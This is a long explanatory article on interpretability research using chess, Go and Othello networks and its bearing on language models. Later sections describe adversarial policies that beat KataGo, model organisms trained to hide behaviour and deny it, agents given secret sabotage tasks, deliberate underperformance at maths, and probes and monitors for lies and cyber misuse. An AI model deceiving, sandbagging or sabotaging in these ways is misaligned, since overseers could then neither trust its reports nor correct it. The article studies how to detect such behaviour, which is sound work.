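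Bhaskar and colleagues then trained the system on explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger language model from OpenAI, for positions drawn from 15,000 examples. In each of seven rounds of self-improvement that followed, the system explained the positions after its three most promising moves, and another language model combined these explanations into a new explanation of the original position. They discarded the new explanation if its line was illegal or Stockfish judged it worse than the old one, and trained the system on the rest, much as AlphaZero learns from its own search.

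Queen's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven self-improvement rounds, on a scale anchored to online blitz ratings. Leela's network alone is still stronger, a gap that Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words. To test how much Queen depends on Leela, they replaced Leela's activations with a written list of the pieces and their squares. They ran this test before the self-improvement rounds, when Queen was rated 1782. The version without Leela was rated 514, as was a version with Leela but without the training questions. That is probably the bottom of the scale, because another model in the study got the same rating after losing all 32 of its games. The language model therefore needs Leela's knowledge to play, and has to learn to read it.

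Stockfish checked the moves. A mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the prose, with a score from 1 to 5 for the correct use of chess ideas:

| Model | Rating | First move not a mistake | No mistake in the whole line | Use of chess ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.30 |
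| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.61 |

The strongest player of the three has the worst score for chess ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded its own work, which may have raised its score, but Bhaskar and colleagues agree that the strongest player's weakness in explaining chess ideas is real. The self-improvement rounds reward good moves and lines, so a false statement about a fork or a pin can go uncorrected as long as the move is sound.

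None of this shows that the prose describes what Leela computes. Bhaskar and colleagues were concerned that Queen might simply copy Leela's move and make up a justification, so they tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them, which rules out simple copying. But it also means that Queen was not explaining Leela's choice in more than half of these positions, and it could still be justifying its own moves after the fact.

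A better test would be to change Leela's activations and read what Queen then writes. When Lin and colleagues copied a feature so that a rook seemed to defend h7, Leela became less likely to capture there. If Queen's explanations are faithful to the network, they should mention the rook's defence when the same change alters Leela's move.

Queen is also unlikely to yield concepts that people lack, because its vocabulary comes from a language model trained on human text. In another experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the GPT-written examples with templates built from Stockfish's old hand-written formula. The resulting system was stronger at all four stages they compared, but people had still chosen its vocabulary.

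### How human play changed

People had been learning from superhuman engines without these methods, and the effect is clearest in Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go engine KataGo to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

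Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before 2016, the first new move of a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap narrowed to 0.09, as new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

Memorising the engine's moves can't explain all of this improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the professionals also improved on the moves that differ from KataGo's first choice, which are about 60% of the total. Moves played right after an opponent had left the engine's preferred line improved too, as did moves 21 to 50, by which point practically every game is new. The players had learned something they could apply in unfamiliar positions, though it may have been many local patterns rather than a few general concepts.

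Access to an engine seems to have helped Go players more than seeing its games. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) finds that players improved little after AlphaGo's debut but clearly improved once they could use open-source engines and analysis tools themselves. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) describe a natural experiment that supports this, in which Korean players without access to such engines during army service did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Players with an engine can investigate why a particular move fails, which the four grandmasters couldn't do. A fair trial of teaching extracted concepts should therefore also compare it with the same number of hours using an ordinary engine.

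The effect is much harder to find in chess. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players from 1985 to 2021. The quality of their decisions improved steadily over the period, and the arrival of neural-network engines had no significant effect on the best players. Even so, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style".

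The most likely reason for the contrast is that chess players had already been training with superhuman engines for more than a decade when AlphaZero appeared, so they may have had less left to learn. Go players had no comparable engines to learn from. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has reached a Go rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero was measured at 5,185. The data also end in 2021, only about three years after Leela made a network like AlphaZero's available to everyone.

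## Using board games to grade interpretability tools

In a board game, the rules determine the exact position after any sequence of moves, so a program can check the output of a tool that reads a model's activations. There is no such answer key when a language model processes a novel, because nobody can list everything the model should represent. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) recommended chess for this reason, as a way to measure how well language models track a situation that their input describes only indirectly.

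### Recovering the board from a list of moves

AlphaZero and Leela receive the position itself, so finding a piece's location in their activations proves little. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models that have to infer the position from the text of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They learned only to predict the next character in 16 million online games between people. The larger model makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish 16 at its weakest level, about 1300 Elo. It does more than replay stored games, since by the tenth turn every game in a sample of 100 differed from all the training games.

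Karvonen fitted a linear probe for each square, with 13 possible answers: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece belonging to either the player to move or the opponent. Another probe had to tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. These are the accuracies on new games:

| Model | Contents of a square | Player's strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
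| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Even when the model's weights are random, the probes get about three squares out of four right, probably because most squares are empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game.

Karvonen then edited the board inside the network. For each of 5,000 positions, he picked a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted that piece's vector from the activations and sampled five new moves, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Legality on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, so at least 6.6% of the moves (92.0 minus 85.4) were legal only if the piece was gone, such as a queen moving to the square of a deleted pawn.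 This suggests that the edit did more than stop the model from moving the piece, because a model that still represented the pawn there would hardly ever play such a move. In one example, however, the edit also made the other pawns harder to read.

To get a vector for player strength, Karvonen subtracted the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from those in 2,000 games by strong ones. Adding this vector to the larger model raised its score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector helped much more, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. This is probably because the model predicts the moves that the players in a given game would make, and random moves look like weak play. The strength probe classified 99.4% of these games as weak. The model played poorly in them at least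 partly because it was imitating weak players, which would not have been clear from its results alone.

High probe scores on ordinary games can still be misleading. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a study of OthelloGPT, a language model trained on move lists from Othello. In Othello, players place discs and flip any enemy discs trapped between their own. A version of the model trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening but reject the same move after a different opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can rely on memorised patterns in the move lists even when the board can be read from it almost perfectly.

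### Two measures for sparse autoencoders

A probe is trained on the answers, so it's a natural standard for methods that have to manage without them. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* made this comparison with more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each of two networks, Karvonen's 8-layer chess model and OthelloGPT. Both of its measures use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are:

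F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage is the highest F1 score that any single feature achieves in detecting a known property, such as "there is a knight on f3", averaged over all the properties. Reconstruction can use several features to detect each property. It uses 1,000 games to find every feature that indicates a property with at least 95% precision. In 1,000 other games, it marks a property as present whenever one of its features is active, then compares the resulting board with the real one.

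The two can differ widely. Suppose there is a knight on f3 in 400 positions, and four features each detect it in a different 100 of them, depending on where the pawns are. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1, and the coverage of this property, is 0.4. Together the four features find the knight every time, so reconstruction is perfect. The best scores for the contents of the board were:

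| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recover much of the board without labels, but almost none of it from a random network. They also miss information that the probes find. How much they miss in chess is unclear, because a breakdown by property in the same paper gives only 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

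The Othello gap may be smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues reused the 2024 scoring method and found that it divides by 192 properties but scores only 128, leaving out the 64 for empty squares. Othello coverage therefore can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the published 0.52 has the same ceiling, the corrected score is 0.78. The probe's 0.99 is above the ceiling, so it must come from a different calculation.

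For ideas closer to strategy, the random network is an even more important comparison:

| Concept | Linear probe | Best feature, trained network | Best feature, random network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The last column is needed to interpret the queen's score of 0.96, because a feature that only tracks how long the game has lasted can predict fairly well whether the queens are still on the board. The score for "can give check" may tell us even less. A feature that is always active has perfect recall, so for a property that holds in 35% of positions its F1 is 2 × 0.35/1.35, or 0.52. Even the probe detects forks and pins poorly, so the network may not represent them linearly, or at all.

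The researchers also didn't count pieces on their starting squares, because an autoencoder can place them from a character's position in the text. An autoencoder trained on activations after the first layer, which contain very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction with these pieces included and 0.01 without them.

The measures also showed that dictionaries with 8,192 features represented the board better than those with 4,096. The two sizes had looked equally good on the usual measures, which were the number of active features and how well the network worked with the reconstructed activations. In 2026, Cao and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder on OthelloGPT and found that reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, even though each had roughly 220 active features.

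### Detecting errors from the activations

Recovering a board is a modest achievement when a program could have computed it anyway. Litman says the major hope for this kind of research is to recognise trouble inside a model before it shows in the model's behaviour. Researchers can use games to test this too, because the rules or a strong engine can identify the errors.

Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into Othello games and tried to detect them from OthelloGPT's activations. A linear probe trained on labelled examples told legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations travel from one move to the next:

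step length = ‖activations after this move − activations after the previous move‖

An illegal move tends to produce a shorter step than is normal at that stage of a game. The detector scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder raised this to 75%, but that figure is probably a little optimistic because it comes from the best of eight autoencoders on the same 500 games.

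This detector can't give advance warning, because it compares the four steps before a move with the four that start at it, so it has to wait for three more moves. The researchers also tested it on errors they had inserted. OthelloGPT made at least one illegal move in 11.5% of the games it generated, and these errors may look different from the inserted ones.

Leela seems to solve some chess puzzles in an earlier layer and then get them wrong, which suggests another kind of alarm. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* used the published solutions to find these puzzles, but an alarm would have to work without solutions. Flagging every position where an earlier layer's top move differs from the final one would raise far too many alarms, because the middle layers' ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking. Flagging only the positions where the final feed-forward step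 changes the top move looks more promising. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the right move was still on top after the last attention step, and only the final feed-forward step replaced it. Nobody knows how often that step replaces a bad move with a good one, and the alarm's usefulness depends on that.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

The hardest test so far comes from Go, where players surround territory with stones and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program trained much like AlphaZero, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent started with random weights and played frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones with more search. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict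 KataGo's replies, which required access to the network's outputs but not its weights.

The first opponent exploited a detail of the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained again. The second opponent gets KataGo to build a group of stones in a closed loop, then slowly surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo usually has several chances to save the group with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find.

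KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the opponent while running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it plays well beyond the level of the best humans. With ten million simulations per move, it lost 36 of 50. The opponent loses to amateurs, so it is exploiting a specific weakness rather than playing better Go. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including a game in which the bot started with nine extra stones.

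KataGo's value output gave little warning of the capture, typically showing a win probability above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it happened. The researchers found the flaw without interpretability tools. One of them had constructed a board position that misled KataGo, which inspired the project, and they then trained an opponent to beat it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it without finding the flaw.

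A concept probe would have needed someone to define "a group in a closed loop" first, and nobody had a reason to. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need the definition, but loops are rare in normal games, so it would have had few examples to learn from. Even if it had learned a feature for loops, that feature alone would not have shown that KataGo misjudges them.

### Explaining the failure afterwards

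Wang and colleagues then looked for the known flaw in the activations. They made pairs of positions in which moving or recolouring one or two stones breaks the loop but changes almost nothing else. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (grids of activations that cover the board) differed strongly across the whole board. These channels showed no unusual difference in a control pair where the loop was already broken. The same channels had changed in a later version of KataGo, whose developer had added loop positions to its training.

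This links the channels to loops but doesn't explain the mistake. The old and new versions of KataGo start to diverge several layers before layer 26, so Wang and colleagues think that layer may show an effect of the problem rather than its cause. The natural next test would be to intervene on these channels. If KataGo then saved its group, the case for a causal role would be much stronger.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) concludes from how Go programs play that they fail to represent loops. But the activations show that part of KataGo's network clearly responds when a loop is complete, so the program may detect the loop but misjudge whether the group is safe. A probe for loops could then score highly on a network that keeps losing because of them.

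Tseng and colleagues also tested whether convolutions cause the flaw, since each one covers only a small area of the board, which might make a large loop hard to judge. They trained a transformer to play Go at professional level, and it lost to the same kind of attack, so convolutions can't be the whole explanation. They now suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same blind spots. Training KataGo against new attackers for nine rounds didn't remove the flaw. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train this KataGo, beat it in 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move.

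### Adding one or two meaningless stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found failures in single positions instead of whole games. They added one or two stones that make no difference to a position, such as a stone deep inside territory one side already owns, and looked for cases where the program then gave a badly wrong answer.

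To judge whether a stone is meaningless, they used KataGo with 800 simulations as an examiner. Its win probability could change by at most 0.1, while the target's had to be wrong by at least 0.5. The examiner is slow, so they derived a quick check:

|target's value with the stones − examiner's value without them| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

A position that fails this check can't meet both conditions. The examiner has already evaluated the original position, so only the target has to run again. This check eliminated over 99% of the candidates.

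Each of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games contained a position where adding two stones made KataGo's network, playing without search, choose a losing move. With 50 simulations per move, the attack still worked in 13 of the 19 games. Amateur players reviewed a sample of 100 cases from all the experiments and quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could also see that the target's new move was a mistake in every case where it played without search and in 70% of the cases where it used search.

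Here the researchers found part of the reason by studying the network's failures rather than its activations. The network relies too heavily on the most recent move, so after a pointless stone it gives too little weight to the fight that matters. If so, showing it the same board with a different move listed last should help. Lan and colleagues averaged the policy over two such orderings, and the success rate of one-stone attacks on the network fell from 84% to 58%. The success rate of two-stone attacks fell only from 100% to 89%, so reliance on the last move doesn't explain all the failures.

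These positions are less of a practical threat than the loops, because an opponent can't make KataGo place the useless stone. Neither attack targeted a chess engine. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) still treated why AlphaZero fails on simple adversarial examples as an open question.

### What a good grade requires

Grading a tool first requires an answer key that is independent of both the tool and the network. The rules of the game are enough to determine what is on the board. To judge the quality of a move, researchers usually rely on an engine with a lot of search, but that engine can share the flaw under test. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five loop positions, and it chose a losing move every time, so a human expert had to provide the right answers.

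The tool also needs a baseline to beat. A network with random weights is enough for reading a board, but a tool for finding failures should be compared with a search that doesn't look inside the network. Lan and colleagues ran KataGo's network on an average of about 128,000 positions per game when looking for losing moves. If a feature or probe could cut this to a thousand, its value would be easy to quantify.

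The test positions have to be new in kind as well as in detail, as the probes' loss of accuracy in Chess960 showed. KataGo's defences are another example. After its developer added loop positions to the training, the original attacker won none of 50 games against one new version. Someone who tested only that attack would have concluded that the problem was solved, but further training produced a variant that won 47% of games against the same version at a higher search setting.

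Finally, the prediction has to come before the result. The accounts of KataGo's loops and of Leela's missed mate in one both started from a known failure, and it's much easier to find a plausible cause for a known mistake than to predict the next one. A fair test could use Pálsson and Björnsson's weakened Stockfish networks, each trained without one concept. An examiner would give researchers one of these networks without naming the missing concept. The researchers would inspect its activations, write down which kinds of position it will misplay, and only then let it play them. Their score would be how much worse the network played in those positions than in others of similar difficulty. This would be compared with the score of a second team that could only watch the network play before making its predictions.

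## What carries over to general AI models

Research on chess networks bears on general AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, through an argument with three steps:

1. AlphaZero taught itself chess and became superhuman, and researchers can read human concepts from its network.
2. So a network can be readable even if it never learned from people and outplays them.
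3. So the same methods should work on general models, including future ones that surpass people.

McGrath and colleagues made a weaker prediction, that human concepts are likely to turn up in other networks too. The third step is about methods, which also need labels, a place in the network to look and some way to check the result. Chess supplies all of these unusually well.

### How far the argument holds

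The first step is true of many concepts, but the network without its search plays only at the level of a strong human, and it may not use everything a probe can detect.

AlphaZero settles the part of the second step that concerns human data. That part was never the main worry about language models, because they learn from enormous amounts of human text. The result matters more for their later training, when they learn by trial and error from rewards and could drift away from human ways of thinking.

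The more important question is whether networks stay readable once they become superhuman. If they don't, the methods would fail just when people needed them most. Lomasov and colleagues conclude from their chess transformer that AI systems develop "increasingly alien intelligence" as they optimise for performance, but they compared early and late layers of one network, which is weak evidence about how weak and strong networks differ. Comparisons between language models suggest the opposite. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, and all four tended to work better on the more capable models. The trend is encouraging, but none of these models surpasses people in all areas.

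For the third step, we have a reason to expect some concepts that matter for safety to be readable. AlphaZero has to track material to predict results. Similarly, a model that lies consistently has to track the truth to avoid contradicting itself. This applies only if the model's beliefs really differ from its statements, which is hard to establish.

### Text has no fixed board

AlphaZero's activations are arranged by square, so a researcher interested in a queen on d7 knows roughly where to look. A language model has a separate set of activations for every token, and a conversation can have twenty tokens or a hundred thousand. A probe has to combine its scores for all these tokens.

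Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in conversations with Google's Gemini models. Probes that they trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If the probe averages over tokens, simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose ten tokens are harmful and score 5 each, while all others score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.005 in one of 10,000, so a threshold that suits short prompts misses the long one. One of their remedies, called MultiMax, uses several sets of weights and adds up the highest score that any token reaches on each:

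score = max(v₁ · y) + max(v₂ · y) + …

Here y is a token's activations after a small neural network has processed them, and each maximum is over all tokens. The ten harmful tokens now count the same in a prompt of any length, although a longer prompt also has more harmless tokens that might score highly.

The best of these probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text itself, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model lowered the error rate further. Google now uses such probes in its products. But the probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

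The company Reflection AI reports a stronger result in Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe for the language model Beam is a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one token to the next. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the open-weight model Kimi K3 reading the text. When the researchers replayed attacks that people had adapted to Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Attackers can't react to the probe in a replay, so this doesn't contradict the Gemini result.

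A language model labeled all the training and test data, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that model's reading of a written policy. Similarly, a king-safety probe measures agreement with how Stockfish's programmers defined king safety. Some of the policy probe's lead over Kimi K3 may come from having learned how the labeling model applies the policy.

Probes like these are also much more complicated than the ones McGrath and colleagues used, so some of the computation that identifies harm may happen in the probe rather than in the language model. That hardly matters for a monitor as long as its answers are right, but it makes the probe's accuracy weaker evidence about what the language model represents.

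### Labelling a lie

Researchers can write a program that determines whether a king is in check in any position, but nobody can write one that does the same for deception, so they have to settle for something they can measure. Most recent work leaves intent aside and defines lying as asserting something the model believes to be false.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got nearly exact labels for part of the problem in *Telling FIBS*. They trained their probes mostly on contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the same transcript, as when an assistant misreports what a search tool returned. The transcript alone is enough to determine whether the statement is false, whichever model wrote it, much as the rules of chess are enough to determine whether there is a check. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts, with an estimated 0.74% of labels wrong, although the estimate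 relies on another language model's judgement.

They then tried the probes on AI agents with an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to do something else as well. After each of the agent's steps, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", wrote both possible answers on the agent's behalf, and compared the probe's scores:

suspicion = score for "No" − score for "Yes"

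If the agent has been working on its secret task, "No" is the false answer and should get the higher score. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect of anything in the situation that raises both equally.

Their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing would get 50%. The gap is wider in practical use. On one agent, with thresholds set to flag 1% of innocent steps, a probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage than Kimi K3 did. Accuracy was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

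Even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high. If one step in 10,000 were sabotaged, a monitor with that rate that caught 90% of the sabotage would raise about 110 false alarms for every sabotaged step it caught. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in deployment.

The harder test uses falsehoods that can't be identified from a transcript alone, because the same words would be a lie from one model and honest from another. Models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions, sometimes falsely and sometimes truthfully. On every model except the smallest, all the probes separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%. The researchers had made the task easier by dropping every answer that their judge, another language model, rated as in between. Still, labels from cases that are easy to check carried over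 to cases that are hard to check, which chess research had not shown.

### Probes that react to wording

In chess, a probe for mate threats may be detecting losing positions instead. Lie detectors have the same weakness. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that includes models falsely denying that they know the answer to a hazardous question. One of the benchmark's own probes had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, meaning that it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

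For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this set are denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe could therefore score very well here by reacting to the words "I do not know".

Al Zami and colleagues studied deception directions that can be found without examples of real lies. They have the model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtract the average activations for the honest roles from those for the deceptive ones, much as Karvonen did to get a vector for player strength.

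*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reported that probes built on role-play activations carry over to new datasets better than probes on raw activations. Al Zami and colleagues later added characters who deny what they know. On three of four models, the resulting direction carried over better than probes trained on a single dataset. In a small test, pushing a model's activations along a role-play direction made it disclose a hidden fact less often, so such directions have some effect on behaviour.

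Then they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, the role-play directions did no better than random directions, because they had mostly been tracking the wording.

To isolate the model's knowledge, the researchers used 60 questions it can answer and 60 about private details of real places that nobody can answer. They wrote the same denials after every question and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. The resulting direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. A text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so the direction might partly reflect their topics. A second version, built from better-matched questions, still passed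 all the tests set in advance.

Al Zami and colleagues compared six lie detectors, allowing each to wrongly flag only 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None caught at least half of the lies on any model.

### Goals that nobody can check

Researchers know AlphaZero's goal, because its training rewards only winning. A general model, however, might acquire a goal that nobody intended. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that there are no real examples of highly capable misaligned models to test detectors on. Researchers instead use "model organisms", which are models they train to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it.

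A model trained to claim that the sky is green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe this or learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They therefore trained 13 new ones and looked for signs of the belief in other tasks. One model learned that its user is female and that it should deny knowing this. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. The test uses the same idea as board positions built so that the right move depends on a concept.

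On models that were only following an instruction to lie, the detectors reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gets 0.5. On models trained to lie, the three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning did well, scoring 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning. The researchers also re-examined a well-known deception probe from 2025 and found that its threshold had been set incorrectly. The corrected probe caught 73.2% of lies, down from at least 96%.

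Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of the same model organisms and a new one, and got much better results. AUROC was at least 90% on five of the eight, 81% and 83% on the two with a belief about the user's gender, and 63% on the one that deliberately does badly at maths.

The two sets of numbers measure different things. If every lie scores 3 and every honest denial scores 1, a detector with a threshold of 5, taken from other data, flags nothing. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, even though the AUROC is a perfect 1. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, although the probes had to work without that reasoning. More training data and better probes probably account for some of the improvement, but it's unclear how much.

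A simpler method did as well as the probes here, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the main probe. It compares how likely the model is to output an admission that its answer was untruthful with how likely it is to output a denial. The outputs of these models therefore partly reveal when their answers are untruthful, so results from them are a poor guide to a model whose outputs don't.

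An inspection of the new model organism would find nothing if it never triggered the role in which the model misbehaves, a difficulty that has no counterpart in AlphaZero. The model steers paying business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe recognised false denials to business customers almost perfectly, but flagged only 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, in a sense, the model doesn't have this goal while playing its free-tier role.

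All such tests are also circular. To label a lie, researchers first have to establish what the model believes, which is itself lie detection, so the test sets can contain only lies that someone could already detect by other means. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may be useful as one tool among several, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Sparse dictionaries in language models

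Sparse dictionaries need no labels, so they seemed a promising way around these problems, but an early estimate suggested that they leave out a lot. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) considered replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. He estimated that this usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This damage looks small in the usual scores because a well-trained model needs much more computation for each small improvement. The dictionaries of 2024 are out of date, but this way of measuring them is still useful. For a chess network, the equivalent would be how many Elo points it loses when it plays from reconstructed activations.

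Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also published negative results on using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems where it can measure progress on current models. The team writes that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long chains of reasoning by agents in complex environments (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

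Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. It used to concentrate on breaking networks down into understandable components, and now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only text could miss more.

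Neither team has concluded that dictionaries are useless. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers in the company's fellowship programme call sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". The doubt is about whether features can explain a whole network. The chess work gives little reason to dismiss that doubt, since even the detailed analysis of Leela's missed mate in one left most of the effect of a single pawn unexplained.

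### Putting a machine's concepts into words

Because a language model can write, it can be trained to describe activations in words, which AlphaZero can't do. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Both receive a greater reward the closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals. Together they form an autoencoder that uses text in place of a sparse autoencoder's list of features.

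Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases where the model internally treated its situation as a test without mentioning it. The researchers had to check these findings with other methods, because the training rewards descriptions that are useful to the second copy, even if they are false. Chess could provide a stricter check, because if a general model follows a game from a list of moves, anyone can compare the descriptions of its activations with the real board.

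Another tool, the Jacobian lens, finds words for what a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly, and the lens averages these tables over many places in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by first grouping similar activations and largely ignoring the groups that gave poor results.

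Both tools describe activations in existing words, so they may not be able to express an idea that has no name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing new words that people and machines could both use to refer to the same concept. It argues that each has concepts the other doesn't easily grasp, so understanding AI is partly a problem of communication.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes how to teach a model such a word. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token. The researchers add an embedding for the new word, which starts as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, and write prompts that use the word, with example answers. They then adjust the new embedding to make the model more likely to produce those answers. All other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves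 as before when the word is absent.

Researchers can then ask the model what the word means. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a case in which researchers had trained a word to produce single-sentence answers, and the model gave "lack" as a synonym. The synonym makes no sense to a person, but it was correct for the model, whose replies became much shorter when the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions.

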